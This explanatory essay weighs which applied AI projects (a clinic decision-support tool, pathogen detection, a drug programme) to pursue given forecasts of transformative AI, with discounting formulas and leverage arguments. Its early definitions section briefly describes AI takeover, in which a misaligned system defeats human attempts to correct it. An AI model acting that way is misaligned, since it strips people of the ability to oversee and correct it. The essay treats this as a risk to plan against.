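# Choosing AI applications when transformative AI may come soon

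## The choice and the forecasts behind it

Applied artificial intelligence is anything built with AI for a particular purpose, such as hospital software or systems that watch for new diseases. The choice of what to build has always depended on cost, demand and the team's skills. Some founders, funders and researchers now also take into account that they expect AI to transform the world. They do not know when this will happen, but they think it could be within a few years and could go catastrophically wrong. If it happens that soon, a project that takes ten years to produce results may no longer be needed by then.

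Suppose a team of six has the money for one project. It could build a decision-support tool for clinics, which would read a patient's notes and test results and suggest to the doctor what to check or prescribe. Existing AI models can do most of what this requires, so clinics could be using the tool within a year. The team could instead build a pathogen-detection system, which would read the genetic material in samples of sewage or airport air and use AI to flag organisms that look new and dangerous. The software could be built quickly, but arranging sampling sites, laboratory contracts and agreements with health authorities would delay the system's use by a few years. Or the team could start an AI drug programme, which would take about a decade. Models would propose molecules, and the team would take the best of them through laboratory work, animal tests and clinical trials.

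The people and organizations facing this choice control different things. A founder controls one product and a few years of a small team's time, and has to keep investors and customers satisfied. A philanthropic funder can back all three projects at once and hold some money in reserve. An AI company controls its models, the computing power behind them and the terms on which outsiders use them, so one of its decisions can help or hinder a whole class of applications. A researcher mostly controls which question to work on next.

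### Terms

An *applied AI project* puts AI to a particular use, as opposed to making AI more capable in general. Its *payoff date* is when it starts to deliver its benefit. Its *theory of change* is the chain of causes by which its builders expect it to have the effect they want. The clinic tool's chain is short. The doctor sees a suggestion and acts on it, and the patient does better than she would have otherwise. The detection system needs more links, since the system has to catch the organism early, a health authority has to believe the alarm, and somebody has to act before the outbreak spreads.

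*Transformative AI* means AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for its use in planning, since people mostly want their plans to pay off before it, and plans that mature afterwards will probably be heavily disrupted. The three examples could arrive years apart, and none has a precise starting point. Ord accepts this and compares the threshold to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers inside the cloud cannot say at which step they entered it, but it was a useful landmark when they planned their route from below.

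A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Many forecasters use the word for some other milestone, most often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work.

### What could go wrong

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an outcome that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The usual account begins with a misaligned system capable enough to defeat human attempts to correct it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the moment when AIs are visibly in charge from the "point of no return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

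*Misuse* means people using AI to do enormous harm on purpose, which they could do even with an aligned system. The standard example is an engineered pandemic, because a pathogen spreads by itself once someone has released it. AI that can coach a novice through designing and producing such a pathogen would increase the number of people able to try. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), most of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in the effects of its spread through society.

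*Extreme concentration of power* can happen even if AI does exactly what its owners tell it to. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with AI that replaces these people would not need their cooperation. *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's companion piece to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, describes one such outcome, "technofeudalism", in which the AI is aligned and a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch hold the power.

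In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step, without a coup, as AI replaces them in the economy and in institutions. Governments and firms that no longer depend on human work have less reason to serve human interests. Public discussion often fails to distinguish this from takeover. When one forecaster warned in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

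### What the forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts of early arrival come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its members forecast when AI companies will reach several milestones. An *automated coder* is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

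The group revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder, the date by which he thinks it is 50% likely to have arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought them forward sharply on 10 November.

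Other forecasters predict the dates of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October that AGI was two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

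| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
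| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI (full human cognitive range) | 2028 or 2029 | The Free Press Journal |
| Metaculus users | Chart reproduced in March 2026 | AGI | About 5 years away on average, down from about 50 five years earlier | Forethought |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
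| Forecasting Research Institute experts | June 2026 | AGI (top tenth of experts, capped cost) | Median 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Lee |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. A laboratory could have an automated coder for months before anything changed in hospitals or the labour market. Some forecasts are too vague to check. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, never defines AGI. Without a definition, the term is ambiguous. Playtech reports that 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years.

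The widest gap, though, comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a harder target than the institute's AGI, since it has to beat the best experts and not just the top tenth. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, more than two decades ahead of the expert panel's median.

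They also had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May, while the November forecasts rely heavily on a later study by METR, an independent research organisation. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is using AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the main result: since October 2025, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, guessing AI's share at about 80%. From that share, Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in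 even the most aggressive version of their model.

They then extrapolated in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Continuing the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The main model, filtered to match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, used the same report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to calculate that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds.

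These forecasts mostly rest on the same source, which outsiders cannot check properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

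Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results give some reason to suspect that the 2050 median is too late. They are weaker evidence about when AI will transform the world, because a forecaster can misjudge benchmark scores and still be right that laboratories, regulators and hospitals will change slowly.

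The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members had no common rule on this. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may hold development back has reason to plan on later dates than those in the table.

### Why one year is a poor summary

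Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast shows how these curves work, although his November views have replaced it. It estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads three numbers off the curve. The *mode*, or most likely year, is 2028, where the curve peaks. The median is 2030. The *80% interval*, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some year after 2050.

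The mode and the median differ because the curve is skewed. It rises steeply to its peak and has a long right tail, since AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. The AI Futures Project also expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed over more years. Even the most likely year therefore has a low probability, and Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by his mode.

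The median is not much better as a guide to action. Most people who hear "four years" will think of something like three to five years, but Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond 25. His forecast put 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

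Naming a year also leads people to argue over forecasts that may not conflict. People who worry about AI and people who sell it talk about the next few years because the consequences would be so large if transformative AI came then. Sceptics reply that 10 to 20 years is more probable. Both can be right about the same probability distribution, and Ord says both are right about his. The *AI 2027* scenario took its title from Kokotajlo's median when the project began. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the title stayed partly because 2027 was still his single most likely year. Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. In March Ord expected the idea that transformative AI may come soon to lose credibility when 2027 passed without it, but by November the authors were forecasting 2027 again.

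### What the team has to decide

The six people choosing a project can now use a probability curve for the arrival date, instead of a single year, to consider how uncertainty about that date affects the value of a payoff one, three or ten years away. They then have to decide whether to weight each date by its probability alone. The same work may do more good if transformative AI arrives at one date than at another, a difference known as *leverage*.

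Whether the team's work matters depends on its *counterfactual speed-up*, which is how much earlier the application exists because of the project. If a large company would ship the same clinic tool six months later anyway, the team has brought it forward by six months, however good the tool is.

The three projects also help in different ways. The detection system is an attempt at *differential technological development*, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its team has to ask whether the system would protect anyone, and watch for *capability spillover*, where applied work speeds up AI progress in general. There are two arguments for the healthcare project, and each needs its own evidence. One is that it helps the patients it treats, and the other is that it can help keep the economy serving people as AI takes over more of the work.

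The team can then ask how a possible catastrophe changes the ranking. A drug that arrives in 2036 can't help people who died in a catastrophe in 2031, so a small reduction in the risk of those deaths might be worth more than the drug. The last question is how to divide effort across a *portfolio*, the whole set of projects that a person, funder or community supports, judged together. A funder with thirty grants can back both the clinic tool and the drug programme to cover different dates, but the team of six has to pick one.

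## How an uncertain arrival date changes a project's value

The simplest way to allow for early arrival is to multiply a project's benefit by the chance that it comes in time. If *S* is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the payoff date, then

value = benefit × *S*

A simple estimate counts benefits in full if they come before transformative AI and ignores any that come later. This often undervalues late benefits, but it gives a rough idea of how much a project's value depends on the arrival date.

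In his Forethought essay, Ord says that after writing *The Precipice*, about risks to humanity's survival, he believed there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and its ideas then need another year or more to spread. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book would still have about 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the argument against writing it.

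People can easily give too much weight to the chance that AI will make years of their work pointless, because they imagine how they would feel if it did. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not make the original decision wrong. A 20% chance of wasted work lowers a project's expected value by 20%, so a project that was twice as good as the alternatives would still be the best.

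### The three projects on two curves

Suppose the team of six chose its project in March 2026, when Ord published his essay. The clinic tool would deliver its benefits in March 2027, the pathogen-detection system in March 2029 and the drug programme in March 2036. The team could use two probability curves from the essay. Ord's figures for Kokotajlo's forecast add up to a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, and Kokotajlo also gave about 10% for the first year. Ord's own forecast gives about 10% within three years, 20% within five and 50% within twelve. Drawing straight lines between these points gives rough values of *S* for the three projects' dates.

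| Project | Time to payoff | *S* on Kokotajlo's March curve | *S* on Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic tool | 1 year | 90% | 97% |
| Pathogen detection | 3 years | 70% | 90% |
| Drug programme | 10 years | 27% | 59% |

The two columns describe slightly different events, an ability in Kokotajlo's case and a transformed world in Ord's. The drug programme loses the most in both. To make up for the wait, it would need about 3.3 times the clinic tool's benefit on Kokotajlo's curve, while 1.7 times would be enough on Ord's.

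Ratios of that size are common among real projects. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if the option that looked best before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it would still be best about half the time. He doesn't base this guess on project data, and it also allows for the extra value of working on some problems early. In the interview with Wiblin, he said more loosely that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

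In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. On that forecast, even the clinic tool, the quickest of the three projects, looks risky. If the team started it that month, it would pay off in about November 2027, so its *S* would be roughly 35–65%, about the same as the ten-year drug programme's on Ord's curve. Anyone who accepts the November forecast can no longer avoid the problem by choosing quick projects, and has to ask what happens to a benefit when AI arrives first.

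### Why a fixed yearly rate does not fit

Many organizations already discount future benefits by a fixed percentage per year, and they could account for transformative AI (TAI) by raising that percentage. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) examined how this would work for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. GiveWell used a discount rate of 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance of major changes in the world. The post used a 2022 forecast by Cotra, which gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2040, and converted it to a constant yearly chance *x* over 18 years. Solving (1 − *x*)^18 = 0.5 gives 3.8% a year. The same calculation gives 1.9% for a survey of 738 experts whose median forecast was 2059.

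Raising GiveWell's total discount rate from 4% to 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of its deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by about 45%. The effect is large because much of the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms is higher income many years later.

The post itself calls the constant rate naive and recommends tracking the chance, year by year, that no major change has happened yet. A comparison with Ord's curve shows why. A constant rate of 5.6% a year gives a 50% chance of arrival within twelve years. It would take 16% off the value of a project that delivers its benefits in three years, while Ord's curve would take off 10%. For benefits a hundred years away, the constant rate would leave 0.3% of the value, while Ord's curve gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. The constant rate therefore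 undervalues the detection system and greatly undervalues very slow work, such as founding an institution meant to last for generations.

Most projects also deliver their benefit over many years. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, built a model of how funders could divide their money between "fast" and "slow" interventions. Fast interventions, such as pain relief medicine, help at once and then stop, while slow ones, such as better schooling, produce value for years. In one run of the model, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. When Cook changed only the median arrival date, from 2040 to 2030, the best plan spent more on fast interventions. He warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs and that he built it as an illustration, so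 the direction of the change is more useful than the amounts.

The clinic tool looks less safe when the team counts every year of its use. Suppose it would help the same number of patients each year for ten years. On Kokotajlo's March curve, *S* is 90% for the first year's patients but falls to 27% by the tenth year. Over the whole decade, the tool keeps about half of its value on that curve and a little under four fifths on Ord's. The drug programme's *S* would also fall during its years of use, but on Kokotajlo's curve it is already down to 27% when the first patients would receive the drug.

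The cost of a slow project is uncertain too. If transformative AI arrives in the fourth year of the drug programme, the team can stop and keep the money for the other six. On Kokotajlo's curve, a team that spreads its spending evenly over the decade would on average spend about half of its budget. Its expected benefit falls by almost three quarters, but its expected benefit per dollar spent falls by only about half. Being able to stop early helps only if the team would notice the arrival in time and the money would still be useful afterwards.

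### What happens to a benefit after arrival

Cook assumed that slow interventions do no further good once AGI arrives, because everyone might then be living in a world of plenty, or everyone might be dead. The calculation is the same either way, but the two outcomes are very different for the patients who were waiting for the drug, and which one happens can change which project the team should choose.

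AI may *replace* the project. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2033, three years before the team's drug is ready, and AI systems quickly find a better molecule. If they can also get it through testing within two years, patients have a treatment in 2035 and the team's work has added nothing. But if human trials still take six years, the new molecule reaches patients in 2039, and the team's drug helps patients for the three years before that. How much of the project's value AI replaces depends on the slowest step in getting a treatment to patients, which smarter AI may do little to speed up.

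A catastrophe may *cancel* the drug's value. If AI kills the patients, or permanently ruins the society that would have treated them, even a good drug is worth nothing. The money spent on the programme will also have done nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

The benefit may be *kept* after transformative AI arrives. A patient whom the clinic tool saved in 2027 is still alive when transformative AI arrives in 2033, and no later invention could have saved her in 2027. A reader who commented on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that such a life might even be worth more than GiveWell assumed, because AI could improve or lengthen the patient's later years. The reader would therefore discount life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. The post's author accepted that a saved life might be worth more. Extra income would probably lose value, since the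 same AI might make the recipients much richer anyway. Two charities with the same payoff date can therefore need quite different discounts. So can two uses of one clinic tool, since a feature that saves the clinic some money loses most of its value after arrival, while a warning that prevents a fatal drug interaction keeps its value.

Better AI may also increase a project's value. A detection system that runs from 2029 creates a record of which organisms were circulating where and when. A much more capable AI in 2033 might find patterns in that record that nobody could see when the samples came in, but it could not collect sewage samples from 2029. The record is useful only if somebody has stored it in a readable form and the later system's users have legal access to it, so a team that hopes for this benefit has to pay for storage and documentation now.

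A single project can have several of these outcomes at once. AI might find a replacement for the molecule that a drug programme was developing, while the programme's records of failed molecules become more useful to the AI systems now doing the search.

### A formula for late benefits

The following formula adds these possibilities to the simple discount. It is an illustration, not an established method:

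value = benefit × [*S* + (1 − *S*) × *q* × *m*]

*S* is still the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the payoff date. If it has arrived, *q* is the chance that the transition goes well, meaning that no catastrophe cancels the benefit, and *m* is the share of the benefit that still matters. The value of *m* is 0 when AI replaces everything the project would have achieved, 1 when the benefit is worth as much as before, and greater than 1 when better AI enlarges the benefit.

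The number in the brackets is an average of 1 and *q* × *m*, weighted by the chances of late and early arrival respectively. If *q* × *m* is close to 1, the team can almost ignore the arrival date. If it is close to 0, the formula gives the simple discount again. If it is above 1, early arrival makes the project more valuable. Suppose the detection record would be twice as useful to later AI (*m* = 2) and there is an 80% chance that the transition goes well (*q* = 0.8). With *S* at 70%, the number in the brackets is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.18, so the record is worth 18% more than it would be if transformative AI never came.

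To compare the three projects, the team needs to estimate each one's benefit in a world without transformative AI. Suppose the estimates are 100 for the clinic tool, 150 for the detection system and 300 for the drug programme. These numbers and the values of *q* and *m* in the table below are invented. The table treats each benefit as arriving all at once on the payoff date.

| Assumptions about late benefits | Kokotajlo's March curve: clinic / detection / drug | Ord's curve: clinic / detection / drug |
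|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives arrival (*m* = 0) | 90 / 105 / 81 | 97 / 135 / 177 |
| Half survives, transition probably goes well (*q* = 0.8, *m* = 0.5) | 94 / 123 / 169 | 98 / 141 / 226 |
| Half survives, transition probably goes badly (*q* = 0.2, *m* = 0.5) | 91 / 110 / 103 | 97 / 137 / 189 |
| AI replaces most of the tool and the drug (*m* = 0.1) but sampling sites stay useful (*m* = 1), with *q* = 0.8 | 91 / 141 / 99 | 97 / 147 / 187 |

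On Ord's curve, the drug programme is worth more in every case. Its benefit is twice the detection system's, so a 59% chance of coming in time is enough to keep it ahead. A team that accepts Ord's forecast and these benefit estimates does not need to settle the argument about *q* and *m*.

On Kokotajlo's curve, the ranking depends on *q*, the chance that the transition goes well, and *m*, the share of a project's benefit that survives arrival. The drug programme ranks last if none of its benefit survives, and first if half survives and the transition probably goes well. If *q* and *m* are the same for every project, the drug programme overtakes the detection system when *q* × *m* rises above about 0.14. About a sixth of the drug's benefit must survive for someone who gives the transition an 80% chance of going well, and more than two thirds for someone who gives it 20%. Two people who agree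 on the arrival date and the drug's usefulness can therefore disagree about the programme because one thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

The last row assumes that AI affects the two projects differently. The drug loses most of its benefit because AI finds drugs itself, while the detection system's sampling sites and agreements remain useful with whatever software is best. The detection system is then well ahead on Kokotajlo's curve. This result depends on the guess that AI replaces drug development more easily than it replaces contracts with airports and health authorities. That is plausible for finding molecules, but clinical trials also depend on agreements, volunteers and waiting, so 0.1 may be too low for a drug already in late trials.

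Estimates of *m* are the weakest part of the calculation. A team can look up forecasts for *S*, and people have argued at length about *q*, but there is no data on what happens to half-finished projects when transformative AI arrives. The formula is most useful for checking whether the value of *m* affects which project the team should choose. If the same project wins at *m* = 0 and at *m* = 1, the team doesn't need to agree on an estimate.

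### Arrival is not one moment

Each curve so far has ended in a single event. When a commenter on the Forethought essay asked for milestones that are easier to measure, Ord replied that he wants a deadline for AI-related work such as solving alignment. Even with a more precise milestone, people would still have to work out how it relates to that deadline.

His reply makes sense for people who work on AI safety, but a clinic tool becomes obsolete when clinics can get something better. An ordinary new model from a large AI company could make that happen long before AI transforms the world, in which case *S* understates the tool's risk of obsolescence. The tool could also stay useful for years after AI has passed every test in the laboratory, if hospitals are slow to change.

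*Quickly, There's No Time* lists several dates that people mean by "timelines", including when an AI system has a given ability, when AI has some effect on the physical world, and the point of no return. Which date matters for a project depends on how the project would lose its value. AI can replace a drug only after it has had an effect in laboratories, trials and pharmacies. A catastrophe could make the drug worthless much earlier, because an AI system capable of taking over would not need hospitals to adopt it first.

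The gap between ability and everyday use could be long. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a new superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it would not yet know how a particular company works or have earned anyone's trust. He guesses that getting from there to senior-level performance could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait by pooling their experience, but they could not learn from events that have not happened yet.

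With a gap of five years, AI would replace the team's drug before March 2036 only if the necessary ability arrived by March 2031. On Kokotajlo's March curve, the chance of this is about 47%, compared with 73% if the ability had its full effect at once. The gap does not reduce the danger of a catastrophe in the meantime, so in the formula slow adoption raises *m* but does not change *q*.

An uncertain arrival date also makes the same project worth different amounts in different places. In the comments on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, one reader argued that transformative AI could take years to make much difference in the poorest countries, so GiveWell should not discount its charities by the full chance of arrival. The post's author agreed that this weakened the conclusion. Another reply argued that the delay would change the discount rate by at most a few percent unless some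 scientific problems turned out to be very hard. Neither side had evidence on how quickly new health tools reach patients. For a team choosing between a rich city hospital and a rural clinic in a poor country, the speed of adoption could matter as much as the date transformative AI arrives.

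## Which arrival dates to plan for

Two people can accept the same probability curve and still have good reasons to plan for different dates. How much a date should count depends on its probability and on its *leverage*, the good that a given effort does if AI arrives then:

weight of a date = probability of arrival × leverage

Ord's curve, for example, gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If a year of someone's work would do four times as much good if AI arrives by then as it would if AI arrives later, the two cases should get equal weight, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The plain discount for early arrival accounts only for whether a benefit comes in time. Leverage also depends on who else is working on the problem, what the person can contribute, and how much anyone can still change the outcome.

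Most writing on leverage is about work meant to make the arrival of AI go well, such as safety research and policy, so it applies more directly to the pathogen-detection system than to the clinic tool.

### Arguments for early and late dates

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney (2026) points out that people have argued far more about which arrival dates are likely than about which ones their work could make the most difference under. He lists the considerations on each side.

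One reason to plan for early dates is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each of them counts for more. Their plans can also be more precise than plans for 2045, which rely on guesswork, because they have a fair idea of how developers will build the first very powerful systems and which countries will matter. Finally, people who prepare for early arrival can change course if it doesn't happen, which won't be possible for people still preparing for 2045 when AI arrives.

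One reason to plan for late dates is that many people who work on AI safety are junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work also has to be done in steps, such as negotiating an international agreement or building a movement, and extra effort at the end can't make up for a late start. Anyone who expects the current US administration to ignore advice on AI regulation could try to advise a later one, and Ord told Wiblin that mass unemployment could one day make slowing AI popular with voters. A society with more time to prepare might also reach a much better future, although Delaney notes that autocracies, especially China, are also more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer.

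The level of risk can favour planning for either early or late arrival. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance of happening and would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, while later arrival would carry only a 3% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 8.4 percentage points of total risk, or about 70%, so someone who wants to prevent catastrophe should concentrate on it. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting". But a pessimist may think that early arrival is almost certain to end in disaster whatever anyone does, and would therefore concentrate on late arrival as the only realistic chance of success.

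Both arguments follow from one assumption about how effort affects the chance of success. Delaney refers to a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which effort makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely, and very little when either is nearly certain. If *p* is the chance of success, the gain from a little extra effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). In the example above, *p* is 70% for early arrival and 97% for late arrival, so the same effort achieves about seven times as much in the early case. If a pessimist puts the chances at 5% for early arrival and 50% for late arrival, it achieves only about a fifth as much in the early case. Leverage, like the value of a late benefit, therefore depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

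Delaney finds the arguments for early dates a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of arriving. That is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March curve and about 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls his suggestion very simplistic, since in theory a planner should weigh every date. He also thinks people with identical forecasts should focus on different dates. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts can act at once, so they should focus on very early dates, while people still at school should focus on later ones.

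### When people will make the important decisions

Levin (2026) argues in *Timelines to what?* that planners should stop treating the arrival of some AI ability as a deadline and focus instead on when people make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. People may have already made some of those decisions. Others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity survives that period, people will still have to decide what to use AI for.

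Levin takes his figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI companies fully automate their research by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a later spread for how much decisions in each period matter: 15% of the total importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Slow technical progress isn't his reason for putting so much weight on late decisions. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that once AI has fully automated AI research, he expects AI that beats all humans on the job, probably within a year.

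Levin then adjusts these percentages for leverage. He multiplies the importance of the period before 2029 by 3, leaves the two middle periods unchanged, and multiplies the period after 2036 by 1/3:

- before 2029: 15 × 3 = 45
- 2029–2032: 25 × 1 = 25
- 2033–2036: 20 × 1 = 20
- after 2036: 40 × 1/3 = 13.3

The four results add up to 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Levin calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

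When Levin published the post in June 2026, about two and a half years remained before 2029. Under Greenblatt's original percentages, each of those years was about as important as a year in 2029–2032, at roughly 6% each. With the multipliers applied, a year before 2029 counts for almost three times as much as a year in 2029–2032.

But the multipliers are poorly supported. Levin says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". He got them by crudely reusing the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by his employer, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Following Greenblatt, he favours early dates because they are neglected and because it is easier to plan for a familiar situation. These reasons support a multiplier above 1, but they don't establish whether it should be 1.5 or 5. Levin thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as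 those for milder ones.

In his example, a student can take a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027 or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036. If the student plans only for arrival at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years of ordinary work.

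With Greenblatt's percentages, the degree scores higher than the job, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. This calculation counts the periods up to 2036 and treats all the time before 2029 as part of the course. Levin's multipliers raise the job's score to 90 and leave the degree's at 63. The table shows the same calculation with milder multipliers.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Better option for the student |
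|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | Degree, 63 to 60 |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | Job, 67.5 to 63 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | Job, 75 to 63 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | Job, 90 to 63 |

The job is the better choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so the student can decide without knowing whether the multiplier is 2 or 3. Anyone deciding how far to favour early dates in general does need to know the multiplier, because the share of weight before 2029 ranges from 15% to 44% across the table.

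Levin also combines two sets of numbers that don't match. Greenblatt's percentages describe when people make decisions, while the multipliers describe worlds in which AI arrives early or late. If AI arrives in 2028, many of the important decisions will come in 2030 or 2031. Levin's method gives those decisions no extra weight, even though they belong to a world in which AI arrives early. A fuller calculation would need a separate spread of decision dates for each arrival date.

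The figures are also older than the November forecasts. If someone now assigns 30% of decision importance to the period before 2029 and shrinks the other three periods in proportion, Levin's multipliers would raise that share to 65%, and multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 would raise it to 53%.

AI safety researchers often use "crunch time" to mean a short period in which the most important decisions are made. *What's going on with crunch time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a period could last a day or five years, and could involve one decision by one actor or many decisions by thousands of actors. There may also be no such period, only a gradual decline in what anyone can still influence. A builder can't do much about one decision inside an AI company, but could probably do more to help with thousands of decisions by hospitals and health authorities.

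### What success would be worth

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future it saves is good. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, January 2026) uses this point to question the case for planning for early dates.

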